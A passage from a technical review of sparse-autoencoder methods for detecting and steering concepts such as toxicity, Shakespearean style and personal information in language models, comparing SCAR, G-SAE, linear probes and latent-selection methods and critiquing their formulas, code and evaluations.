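The probe should do at least as well as the supervised latent. Before TopK, the latent is itself a linear probe, but its weights must also help with reconstruction, so it cannot beat the best possible probe on the same activations. Reconstruction could help on new text by discouraging the encoder from relying on chance patterns in the labelled data, but this is an untested guess.

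For steering experiments in the G-SAE paper, Härle and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small separate language model, to recognise Shakespearean style. It reached 88% accuracy, practically the same as the 0.89 of G-SAE's latent. A similar classifier for personal information reached 99%, compared with an average of 0.91 for G-SAE's latents. This second comparison is not like for like, because the classifier is a single detector for privacy violations, while the G-SAE figure averages 24 separate concepts. The results still make it doubtful that G-SAE is an unusually accurate detector.

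A proper test would use the same layer, the same labelled tokens and the same rule for combining tokens for both the probe and the SAE. Both thresholds would be set on validation texts not used for training, and both methods would then be evaluated on a third set of texts and on a different kind of text.

### SAE latents against probes on 113 tasks

The closest thing to such a test uses unsupervised SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including recognising front-page headlines and judging grammar. They took Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text and encoded them with Gemma Scope SAEs. For each task, they selected the latents (usually 16 or 128) whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them.

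Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods improves classification. The five methods, which include logistic regression and a small neural network, are applied directly to the activations. The test picks the best method on validation data, once from the five alone and once with SAE probes included, and compares the two choices on test data. The measure is AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

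An SAE probe performed best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly when SAE probes were among the options. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that might suit SAEs. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the labels. Adding SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these settings.

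The rule for combining tokens turned out to matter a great deal. With last-token activations, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's maximum over all tokens, on 60 of the datasets, the share rose to 19.6%. But the baselines were still using only the last token. A fairer opponent is a probe that learns which tokens to use:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{x_j \cdot q}}$$

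Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the learned vector $v$ detects the concept, and the learned vector $q$ determines each token's weight. Once this probe was available, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. Much of the SAEs' apparent advantage had come from using more tokens. A comparison between G-SAE and a probe could easily have the same flaw.

*Position* (2025), which argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts, draws the same conclusion from these results and from AxBench, a benchmark for detection and steering. It attributes the results to information lost in the SAE's code, which only approximates the activation. This does not apply to a supervised latent, because its encoder row is applied directly to the activation. The 113 tasks therefore do not show that supervised latents perform worse than probes. But they do remove one reason to hope that supervised latents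 would perform better, the idea that an SAE's latents are a better starting point for classification than the raw activation.

Later work mostly agrees with these results. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on eight text datasets with Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a linear probe. A slower method, which learns a dictionary and then searches for the best sparse code separately for each activation, reached 95.8%. Choi and colleagues tested their more reproducible dictionaries on the 113 tasks, using only the best one or five latents, and got results close to those of the best SAEs.

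### New languages and new combinations

SAE probes also often lost more accuracy than logistic regression when the text changed. Kantamneni and colleagues tested both on altered examples from eight tasks, such as translations or unusual spellings of names. In one task, recognising the phrase "living room", the best latent's AUC fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 after translation into French, because the latent responded to the English words and was not active on the French phrase at all.

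A supervised latent might do better, since it is trained much like the probe. But labeled examples in one language do not train it to respond to the concept in another, and SCAR's transfer to ToxicChat does not test whether it would.

Probes have a weakness that supervised latents probably share. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that when directions overlap, a linear rule can work on familiar combinations of concepts and fail on new ones. Suppose insults have the direction $(1, 0)$, politics $(0.8, 0.6)$ and sport $(0, 1)$, and every training text mentions politics.

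| Text | Activation | First minus second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Insult and politics (training, toxic) | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.2 |
| Politics and sport (training, harmless) | (0.8, 1.6) | −0.8 |
| Insult and sport (new, toxic) | (1, 1) | 0 |

The natural rule is to subtract the second coordinate from the first and put the threshold midway between the training texts, at 0.2. This rule misses the insult in the text about sport. A threshold of −0.4 would classify all three texts correctly, but there is no reason in the training texts to choose it. In harder cases, no linear rule works.

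In experiments on artificial data with up to about 500 concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.83 on new combinations of concepts, compared with 0.92 for the slower sparse method. In a toy case with three concepts, even a fully supervised SAE failed to reconstruct the combination missing from its training data. Nobody knows how often this happens in real text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts, so they could not measure this in their experiments on Gemma.

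### What the labels leave in the detector

A supervised latent learns what its labels measure, however well it is trained. According to Perspective's documentation, a score of 0.7 means that seven in ten people would perceive a text as toxic. G-SAE's cutoff of 0.5 therefore labels a text as harmless even if four in ten people would perceive it as toxic. Someone running a children's forum may want a lower cutoff, and would have to retrain the latent or hope that its values still separate texts scoring around 0.4 from the rest.

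Two examples show that G-SAE's toxicity latent can respond to text that contains a swear word but doesn't threaten or insult the reader. It is active throughout the opening line of Philip Larkin's poem "This Be the Verse" and throughout a coarse but admiring sentence about the American politician Maxine Waters, both of which a moderator might well keep.

Training on labels can also teach a latent a shortcut. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, a latent with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. A label loss would train a supervised latent to use this difference, and its test accuracy on the same dataset would look excellent. Kantamneni and colleagues checked which tokens in a 2.8-million-token sample of general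 text an ordinary logistic regression responded to most, and found that it had learned the same shortcut. The same check would work for a supervised latent.

An unsupervised latent may have an advantage only when labels are wrong. CoLA is a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three large language models judge 1,000 of them, and the majority disagreed with the label in 25% of cases. They then trained several detectors on the original labels and tested them against the majority judgements. All had about the same overall accuracy, but on the sentences with disputed labels, a single unsupervised latent did best, a probe on 128 latents came second, and logistic regression on the activations did much worse.

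The likely reason is that the labels were used only to choose the single latent, but they determined every weight of the logistic regression, so it also learned their errors. A supervised latent would probably behave like the logistic regression. The two methods had the same total accuracy, so the single latent must have made more mistakes on the correctly labelled sentences. But where it disagrees with a label, the label is worth checking before training on it.

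## Steering outputs with a supervised latent

Steering can keep a model from generating toxic text, which a toxicity detector can only classify once it exists. SCAR and G-SAE both steer along the supervised latent's decoder column, but SCAR does so within the SAE's reconstruction, while G-SAE adds the column directly to the activation. This choice affects which tokens are steered, how strongly, and whether the SAE's errors affect the generated text.

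### How SCAR steers

As in detection, SCAR's SAE encodes the feed-forward output $x$ of block 25, and the decoded result $x'$ takes its place. To steer, Härle and colleagues change one entry of the code before decoding:

$$z'_0 = \alpha h_0, \qquad z'_i = z_i \ \text{ for all other latents}$$

The supervised latent skips its activation function, so the decoder receives the raw encoder output $h_0$ multiplied by a factor $\alpha$ that ranges from −100 to 100.

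Suppose the latent is active with the value $h_0$, and write $e = \hat{x} - x$ for the reconstruction error. The block's output then becomes

$$x' = x + e + (\alpha - 1)\,h_0\,d_0$$

The last term, the push, grows with $h_0$. At $\alpha = -100$, a latent value of 0.1 becomes −10 and a value of 3 becomes −300. The error $e$ affects every token, including harmless ones, and remains even at $\alpha = 1$, where the push is zero.

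### A sign problem in the formula

With $\alpha = -100$, set to reduce toxicity, the formula changes a token's $h_0$ from 1.5 to −150, which pushes away from toxicity as intended, but it changes an $h_0$ of −1.5 to +150, which pushes towards toxicity. Negative values are common because the label loss trains $h_0$ to be negative on harmless text. Taken literally, the formula pushes hardest towards toxicity on the text that the latent classifies as most clearly harmless.

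The released code corrects this by multiplying negative values by $-\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$, so both tokens end up at −150. But the code skips the activation function only for SAEs with a JumpReLU, and the settings that AIML-TUDA published with the model select TopK. With those settings, the code applies TopK and ReLU before multiplying, so the negative value is already zero and stays zero.

| Latent's value at α = −100 | $h_0 = 1.5$ | $h_0 = -1.5$ |
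|---|---|---|
| Formula | −150 | +150 |
| Code for JumpReLU | −150 | −150 |
| Code for TopK, as published | −150, or 0 if TopK drops the latent | 0 |

The published model therefore steers only on tokens where the latent is active. This makes sense for reducing toxicity, since harmless tokens are not steered. However, it also means that a positive $\alpha$ can amplify toxicity where the latent is already active but cannot introduce it elsewhere.

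The usage examples that Härle and colleagues give for SCAR are harder to interpret for the same reason. The prompt starts a sentence about a woman on the side of the street. With steering off, Llama3-8B's continuation describes her with a sign that reads "I'm hungry" in front of a grocery store. At $\alpha = 100$, the sign is a plea for help from a sex slave, and she is in front of a strip club. The second continuation is more toxic, but steering may not be the only cause, because turning it off in the code also bypasses the SAE and so removes the reconstruction error. Each continuation is also a single random sample. Setting $\alpha = 1$ would be a better baseline, because it keeps the reconstruction error and removes only the steering.

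### SCAR's effect on toxic text

Härle and colleagues had the steered model continue prompts and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective API. Toxicity fell by about 15% on average and by up to 30% for highly toxic prompts. A push that grows with the latent's value should have a larger effect on toxic prompts, although these prompts also leave more toxicity to remove.

Scores on standard benchmarks stayed largely the same, which is good evidence that the reconstruction error does little harm. This is weaker evidence that the push does little harm, because benchmark questions are mostly harmless and, with the published settings, the latent gets no push where it is inactive. The scores also make it unlikely that the experiments used the formula literally, since strong pushes on harmless text would probably have lowered them.

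Steering the unsupervised SAE in the same way lowered toxicity only by making the model produce repeated characters. Perspective gives this text a low score because it contains no insults, so the steering would look successful if toxicity were the only measure.

### How G-SAE steers

G-SAE leaves the activation in place and adds a vector to it. For a single concept, the steered residual stream is

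$$x' = x + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert d_0\rVert_2}\,d_0$$

The fraction scales the decoder column to the length of the residual stream activation, so $|\alpha|$ is the length of the push relative to that activation. If the activation is $x = (3, 4)$, with length 5, and the decoder column is $d_0 = (0, 2)$, with length 2, the fraction is $5/2 = 2.5$. At $\alpha = -0.4$, the push is $-0.4 \times 2.5 \times (0, 2) = (0, -2)$, which moves the activation to $(3, 2)$. The push has length 2, or 40% of the activation's length. The length of the decoder column cancels out, so the same $\alpha$ gives pushes of the same relative size for different concepts.

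No reconstruction error enters the model, because the decoded activation is never used. This is a real advantage. When Härle and colleagues did insert the toxicity G-SAE's reconstruction into the language model for a benchmark, it scored 0.81 on the scale where 1 means no loss of predictive quality. (SCAR could avoid the error too, by adding only the term $(\alpha - 1)h_0 d_0$ to the original output.)

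With a single concept, G-SAE steers every token by the same relative amount, so it applies as much detoxification to a recipe as to a threat. The benefit is that steering begins before the first insult, whereas SCAR's published code steers only once the latent becomes active.

### Several concepts at once

For more than one concept, G-SAE adds a weight $\gamma_i$ for each:

$$x' = x + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\gamma_i\,\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert d_i\rVert_2}\,d_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{to reduce concept } i\\ 1 - z_i & \text{to increase it}\end{cases}$$

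The paper's formula has one $\alpha$ in front of the sum, but the settings it lists use a separate $\alpha$ for each concept. To reduce toxicity and add Shakespearean style together, Härle and colleagues used −1.0 for toxicity and 0.2 for style. If the toxicity latent is 0.8 and the style latent is 0.3 on a token, the toxicity push is $-1.0 \times 0.8 = -0.8$ times the length of the stream, and the style push is $0.2 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.14$ times that length. The weights, here 0.8 and 0.7, make each push smaller when the text already has the desired property.

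Steering one concept uses only the decoder columns, without running G-SAE itself, which is how the paper describes steering in general. When steering several concepts, the encoder also has to run on every token because the concepts' weights depend on the code.

These weights can't explain the good results on toxicity, although Härle and colleagues also credit them there, on the grounds that they allow more precise changes than a constant push. The toxicity experiment involved only one concept, and the paper sets the weight to 1 in that case, so the push was constant.

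For personal information they used $\alpha = -3$, although they give −1 to 1 as the practical range and warn that larger magnitudes may push the text out of distribution. This can work partly because the push is weighted by the latents' values. On an ordinary word, the 24 latents are close to zero and so is the push, but on a surname whose latent has the value 0.9, the push is 2.7 times as long as the residual stream.

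The same weights probably make the push come too late. A language model predicts each token from the activation at the token before it, so preventing a surname after "Name:" requires a push at the colon. The colon carries no privacy label, so the latents stay inactive there and the weight is close to zero. The model can then output the first part of the surname before the push begins. This should be less of a problem for steering toxicity, because the toxicity latent stays active throughout a toxic sentence. Steering privacy with a constant push at a lower $\alpha$ would be a simple test of this explanation.

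### Results on four models

Härle and colleagues tested toxicity steering on four models. Reduction here means one minus the ratio of steered to unsteered toxicity.

| Model | Block | α | Toxicity reduction | Loss in grammar and spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 11 | −0.4 | 91.2% | 1.1% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 11 | −0.4 | 86.5% | 1.3% |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | −0.4 | 86.0% | 12.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 19 | −0.6 | 92.9% | 0.8% |

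The method clearly works on models other than the one it was developed on, including Google's Gemma2 and a Llama model already trained to follow instructions. The exception is language quality in Llama3-70B, which falls about ten times as much as in the other models. Härle and colleagues don't mention this on the G-SAE project page, where they summarise the judges' verdict as no notable degradation in grammar or coherence.

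The cause could be where the push is applied. Llama3-70B has 80 blocks, so block 14 is less than a fifth of the way through, compared with about a third for block 11 in Llama3-8B. The push then passes through about 65 more blocks, which may amplify its side effects. But the paper gives only one setting for each model, so the cause could equally be an unsuitable $\alpha$ or a poorly trained decoder column. Testing a range of blocks and strengths on the larger model would be more useful than testing another small model, because the larger model is more relevant to practical use.

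For Llama3-8B, Härle and colleagues varied the steering strength, the block, the number of active latents and the total number of latents, and settled on $\alpha = -0.4$, block 11 and G-SAE's usual latent counts. Steering a single concept with G-SAE uses only one decoder column, so the latent counts affect it only through training. For Shakespearean style, a weaker steering strength of $\alpha = 0.2$ worked best.

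### Why a strong push breaks the text

Every block in a Llama model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so adding a long steering vector shrinks everything else in the stream. If the steering vector is perpendicular to the original activation and $\alpha$ times as long, the original content shrinks to $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ of the size it would have without steering.

| Push relative to the stream | Size of the original content after rescaling |
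|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% |
| 0.4 | 93% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 32% |

At a steering strength of 0.4, later blocks still receive nearly all the information they would without steering. At 3, the steering vector dominates, and the remaining information about the sentence may be too weak for the model to continue it sensibly. Strong steering in the AlignSAE swap test similarly produced the right kind of fact, but not the correct one for the person.

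This may also explain the repeated characters. If every token gets the same dominant vector, the activations at different positions become nearly alike, and the model predicts much the same next token each time.

SCAR's values of up to 100 are on a different scale. Its code standardises the feed-forward output before encoding and reverses this after decoding. The published settings turn standardisation off, but the code ignores them. The standardised output has a length of about 64, so with a decoder column of length 1, a latent value of −150 contributes a vector more than twice as long as the output it modifies. But that output is only one block's addition to the residual stream, so the vector is smaller relative to the whole stream. Only six blocks come after the change, compared with about twenty in G-SAE.

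Because of the ReLU, SCAR's supervised latent is never below zero during training, so the decoder never learns to produce a sensible activation for −150. Setting the latent to zero removes what the SAE attributes to toxicity. Setting it far below zero relies on the opposite direction representing something like politeness, which training does not ensure.

Even moderate steering can change what a text means. Härle and colleagues show eight prompts whose unsteered continuations have toxicity scores of 0.90 or more. With G-SAE at $\alpha = -0.4$, all eight scores fall to 0.01. One prompt is a news report that breaks off just as one person calls another "stupid". The steered model completes the insult with "visitor", and the other person replies with a reminder of how important visitors are. The result is grammatical and harmless, but it turns a quarrel into a conversation about hospitality.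 That change would be a serious error in a news summary, though it would be acceptable in a chatbot's own remarks.

The Shakespeare samples show smaller flaws. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the steered model continues a plain modern sentence with "a thing of boding and a presage", followed by the invented word "moughty". The style is recognisable, and the classifier labels the text as Shakespeare.

### The scorer also supplied the labels

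For both SCAR and G-SAE, Perspective API supplied the toxicity labels used to train the latent and also scored the outputs. If Perspective wrongly gives a certain word high scores, the latent learns to respond to that word, steering makes it rarer, and measured toxicity falls even if the text is no less hostile. Steering could also leave in a politely worded threat that Perspective misses, and neither the training nor the test would reveal it.

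The other concepts vary in how independent their scores are.

| Concept | Labels for training G-SAE | Scorer for steered text |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Perspective scores, cut at 0.5 | Perspective |
| Shakespearean style | Original and modern lines | DistilBERT trained on the same collection |
| Personal information | Word labels in pii-masking-300k | Presidio, a separate privacy tool |

The style classifier detects Shakespearean lines with 80% recall and 95% precision. It was trained on the same collection as the latent, so it may give high scores to the same superficial signs, such as "shall" and "thy". Presidio, the most independent of the three scorers, counts privacy violations in the steered text. The score is the percentage reduction in violations compared with the unsteered model.

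Härle and colleagues also tested SCAR with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and Ethos, a dataset of online comments labelled for hate speech. Llama Guard did not supply SCAR's labels, so a fall in its score is better evidence that the change in the text is not specific to Perspective. However, what it measures differs somewhat from Perspective, because it looks for categories of unsafe content, and a remark can be rude without falling into any of them.

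Neither classifier is designed to notice broken text. For G-SAE, Härle and colleagues added a judge, the language model Llama3.1-70B-instruct, which receives the prompt and the continuation and answers questions about grammar, fluency, coherence and repetition. Their SuccessRate is the average of the two kinds of score. For toxicity it is

$$\text{SuccessRate} = \frac{(1 - \text{Perspective score}) + \text{judge score}}{2}$$

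A complete failure shows up in the average of the two parts. A model that writes only repeated characters would get about 1 for the first part and 0 for the second, or 0.5 overall, while Llama3-8B gets 0.89 without steering and 0.98 with G-SAE.

SuccessRate is less sensitive to partial failure. The two SuccessRates, together with the 91.2% reduction in toxicity and the 1.1% loss in grammar and spelling, imply an average toxicity of about 0.21 before steering and 0.02 after it, if the judge score measures grammar and spelling. A method that achieved the same reduction but ruined one text in ten would have a SuccessRate of about 0.94, still well above that of the unsteered model. SuccessRate could hide Llama3-70B's 12% loss in the same way, so reporting toxicity and the judge score separately is more informative.

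A fall from 0.21 to 0.02 is a 91% relative reduction but a difference of only 0.19 on Perspective's scale. G-SAE is slightly more effective than SCAR if SCAR's average reduction of 15% is a difference on that scale, but far more effective if it is a relative reduction.

The labels contribute less than SCAR's experiment suggested. With G-SAE's steering method, the best latent of the unsupervised SAE reached a SuccessRate of 0.95 on toxicity, compared with 0.98 for the supervised latent. The unsupervised latent's samples are worse, and one repeats "I'm not going to let them go" until the text is cut off, but the unsteered model also falls into loops. The repeated characters in the SCAR experiment therefore probably came partly from multiplying by large factors, not only from the missing labels.

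The judge's instructions also differ between concepts. For toxicity, it must consider whether the continuation makes sense and follows the prompt. For personal information, it must assess only structure and style and ignore content, meaning and accuracy. Repeated names and email addresses count as valid. This is because the data contain many database records in which odd values are normal. But the experiment with the strongest steering, at $\alpha = -3$, therefore had the most lenient check on whether the text still made sense.

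## Using labels after training instead

The best latent of an unsupervised SAE steered toxicity almost as well as G-SAE's supervised latent, so it may be enough to download a public SAE and use labelled text only to choose, combine or clean up its latents.

An early result favouring this approach came from Aleksandar Makelov's 2024 workshop paper, *Sparse autoencoders match supervised features for model steering on the IOI task*. In the IOI (indirect object identification) task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task suits this comparison because researchers know which properties of the sentence matter, such as the names and their order, but few concepts are so well defined. On more open-ended text, in the 2025 benchmark AxBench, SAE steering did worse than simple baselines. Several groups have since tried to find out whether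 the SAEs or the choice of latents caused the poor results.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

People usually choose a latent by looking at the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, choose it by what it does to the output. They first multiply the latent's decoder column by the matrix that converts the model's final vector into token scores, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens. These are the words the latent should promote. Then they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the latent strongly amplified, and compute an output score:

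$$S_{\text{out}} = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The full definition also subtracts the same quantity for the unsteered model, but this makes little difference on a neutral prompt. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rank no lower than 100th out of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, so the score is almost equal to $p$.

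An input score measures the opposite role. It is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens. Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Latents in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and the reverse was true in the last third. Few latents scored high on both.

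Two latents from the smaller model illustrate the difference. One in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near 0. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another, in layer 22, promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81 but an input score of 0. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Someone who chose latents by the text that activates them would have preferred the layer 8 latent.

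Arad and colleagues then removed the AxBench latents with low output scores and measured how well the rest steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. AxBench rates each response from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction, then takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

| SAE steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
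| Repeated by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper's claimed two- to threefold improvement is relative to the published result. The scores are 1.9 and 1.2 times those of the group's own unfiltered run.

Even this smaller gain needs careful interpretation. AxBench pairs each concept with one particular latent, so when the filter rejects a latent, it drops the concept too. The filtered average therefore covers only concepts whose latents passed, while the competing methods' scores cover all concepts. For someone who wants to steer toxicity, a low output score is a useful warning, but they still have to find another latent.

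The score may also miss some useful latents because it measures only whether particular tokens become more likely. A latent for a polite or archaic style could slightly change the probabilities of many words without making any one of them likely after "In my experience,".

### Matching latents to labelled topics

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use labels to find the candidates. Their labels are the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, in forums on subjects such as sports, law and cooking. A latent counts as predicting a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, and they pick whichever share works best for that latent and tag. They then score the match with a modified F1:

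$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses, $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a constant set to 0.001. Suppose 100 of 5,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a latent flags 80 of these and 10 others. Its ordinary F1 is 0.84. With the modification, each false alarm counts about 20 times as much, and the score falls to 0.42. The modification makes scores for rare and common tags comparable and favours latents that seldom respond to posts without the tag.

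Jørgensen and Hansen discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then keep the 50 best matches. They steer the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B by fixing the latent at a high value, with a separate strength for each latent. The AxBench score came close to the published result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, on several forums, but prompting still did better.

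Simpler concepts explain part of the improvement. A tag such as "baseball" is easier to work into a text than many automatically written descriptions, and prompting also scored higher with tags. But on the rating for the concept alone, latents scored nearly as high as prompting, unlike with the automatic descriptions. The labels therefore seem to have led to better latents as well as easier concepts.

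Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which is surprising given Arad and colleagues' results. This is possibly because latents active on a large share of a post's words tend to follow the topic rather than a single word, and such latents may steer well even when they aren't chosen by output score.

The main limitation is again the selection of concepts, since the average includes only the 50 best matches between latents and human labels. This shows that some of the SAE's latents fit a human label and steer towards it, but not how often a concept chosen beforehand would have such a latent.

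The latent that best matches a concept statistically may not be the best one for steering either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the top-ranked latents was suboptimal across several methods and tasks. Latents whose directions were similar to a probe's steered about equally well, so including neighbouring latents may help when a concept is split across several.

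### Interpretable latents are not always useful ones

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a clear description is a good sign that a latent steers well, which would make latents easy to select. The study covered 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE types and six levels of sparsity. It measured interpretability by automatic labelling, and steering by AxBench's method on 100 latents per SAE.

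Kendall's rank correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its usefulness for steering was 0.298. This means that in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active latents. With 520 or 820 active latents, it was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. G-SAE has 2,048 active latents, well outside the tested range, but the trend gives no reason to expect that its readable latents steer well.

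Wang and colleagues also propose their own way of choosing latents. They amplify a latent and measure how much the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens changes, in either direction. Latents with large changes steered better than those chosen by output score:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
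| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These scores imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13% over the output score, but the abstract gives an average gain of 52.52%. Wang and colleagues also tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which probably makes the gains look larger than they would be on new concepts.

They report that the correlation with interpretability vanishes after selection (−0.07). But this figure is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, and an SAE that already steers well has less to gain, so it doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best latents.

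A label can correctly describe when a latent is active but mispredict what steering with it does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) gives an example from an SAE for the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B. One latent is most active where the model says that it is only an AI, so one would expect steering towards it to produce more of these disclaimers. Without steering, they appeared in 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity. When the added steering vector was about a third as long as the average residual stream activation, the model often took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. At twice that strength, the disclaimers were gone.

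Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, though a similar switch in Gemma-2-2B was clean. It is unclear how common such cases are. A search of the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents found no other coherent switch, but strong steering had already damaged most of the text. Standard checks for loops and length did not detect damage even where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal, so steering studies that rely on them could miss broken output.

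### Cleaning a steering vector

With a labelled dataset, one can also use many latents at once. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tries to remove accidental features of the dataset from an ordinary linear probe or difference-in-means vector. The method encodes the labelled texts with a public SAE, finds the $k$ latents that best separate the two classes, and multiplies their values by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100. It then decodes the result, adds back the reconstruction error, and computes the vector from these altered activations.

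For a difference-in-means vector $v$, the whole procedure reduces to one line. Multiplying a latent's value by $m$ adds $(m-1)$ times its contribution to the activation, so the new vector is

$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{j \in I} (\bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-})\,d_j$$

where $I$ is the set of chosen latents and $\bar z_j^{+}$ and $\bar z_j^{-}$ are a latent's averages on texts with and without the concept. Take the earlier vector $(1.2, 0.2)$, with toxicity in the first coordinate and informality in the second. Suppose one chosen latent has the column $(1, 0)$ and is more active on toxic texts by 1. With $m = 10$, the new vector is $(10.2, 0.2)$. The informality is still there, but it has shrunk from a sixth of the toxicity component to a fiftieth. The method "denoises" by drowning out the noise, which works only if the chosen latents are themselves free of it.

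Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts, including sycophancy and positive product reviews, with 50 prompts each. They measured how many more outputs showed the concept than without steering. The abstract reports that the method raised this success rate by 4–16%, meaning percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B, although the smallest gain there was actually 2. The averages over the six concepts are:

| Gain in percentage points | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
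|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| Difference in means | 6.7 | 1.0 |

Some of the gains are small because the plain vector left no room for improvement. On political speech, for example, Gemma succeeded on 42 of 50 prompts without steering and on all 50 with every method. Tuning is a larger concern. For Llama, Zhao and colleagues tried 35 combinations of $k$ and $m$ in addition to the steering strengths, and they list no separate prompts for choosing among them. Each prompt accounts for two percentage points, so the best of many settings could beat the plain vector by a few points through luck.

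### SAE-SSV step by step

*SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025) learns the steering vector itself, as changes to a few latents. The sentiment experiment uses 10,000 movie reviews, half positive and half negative, and a public Llama-3.1-8B SAE with about 32,000 latents.

After encoding every review, He and colleagues compute, for each latent, the variance between the two classes divided by the variance within them. They select the 128 latents with the highest ratios, then train 50 linear classifiers on random subsets of the reviews, using only those latents, and average the weights. They treat latents with large average weights as the most important and keep the smallest number of them that separates the classes best.

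The steering vector $v$ has one entry for each latent but may be nonzero only for the ones they kept. It starts as the difference between the average codes of positive and negative reviews, $\mu^+ - \mu^-$, scaled to length 1. Training then takes negative reviews, changes each code from $z$ to $z' = z + v$, decodes it and lets the language model continue. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert z' - \mu^+\rVert^2 - \lVert z' - \mu^-\rVert^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \beta\lVert v\rVert_1$$

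Each term has a weight. The first two terms reward codes that are close to the positive average and far from the negative average. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ penalises text to which the language model assigns low probability, and the last term keeps the vector sparse.

Expanding the squares shows what each part does. The terms $\lVert z'\rVert^2$ cancel, leaving

$$\lVert z' - \mu^+\rVert^2 - \lVert z' - \mu^-\rVert^2 = -2\,z'\cdot(\mu^+ - \mu^-) + \text{constant}$$

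This falls at the same rate however far the vector has gone, so these terms always push it in the direction of the starting vector. Only the other two parts of the loss can restrain it, and of those, only the language-model loss reflects the quality of the text.

The ablation fits this analysis. Each row gives the outcome of steering negative text towards positive sentiment.

| | Positive | Still negative | Incoherent |
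|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.3% | 79.2% | 8.5% |
| Starting vector, no training | 13.7% | 73.9% | 12.4% |
| No language-model loss | 28.6% | 28.1% | 43.3% |
| Full method | 63.2% | 23.5% | 13.3% |

The untrained vector in the second row may simply have been too short, so the result doesn't prove that training is essential. The trained vector's ten largest entries alone give it a length above 9, compared with 1 before training. Unless He and colleagues rescaled the untrained vector for this test, the comparison mixes the effect of a better direction with that of a longer vector.

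The full method had a higher success rate than four other steering methods on all three tasks and all three models, by 3 to 18 percentage points. The margin was smallest for steering Llama from true statements towards false ones. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the training reviews and judged whether the outputs were positive, which is the same weakness as using Perspective for both labels and scores.

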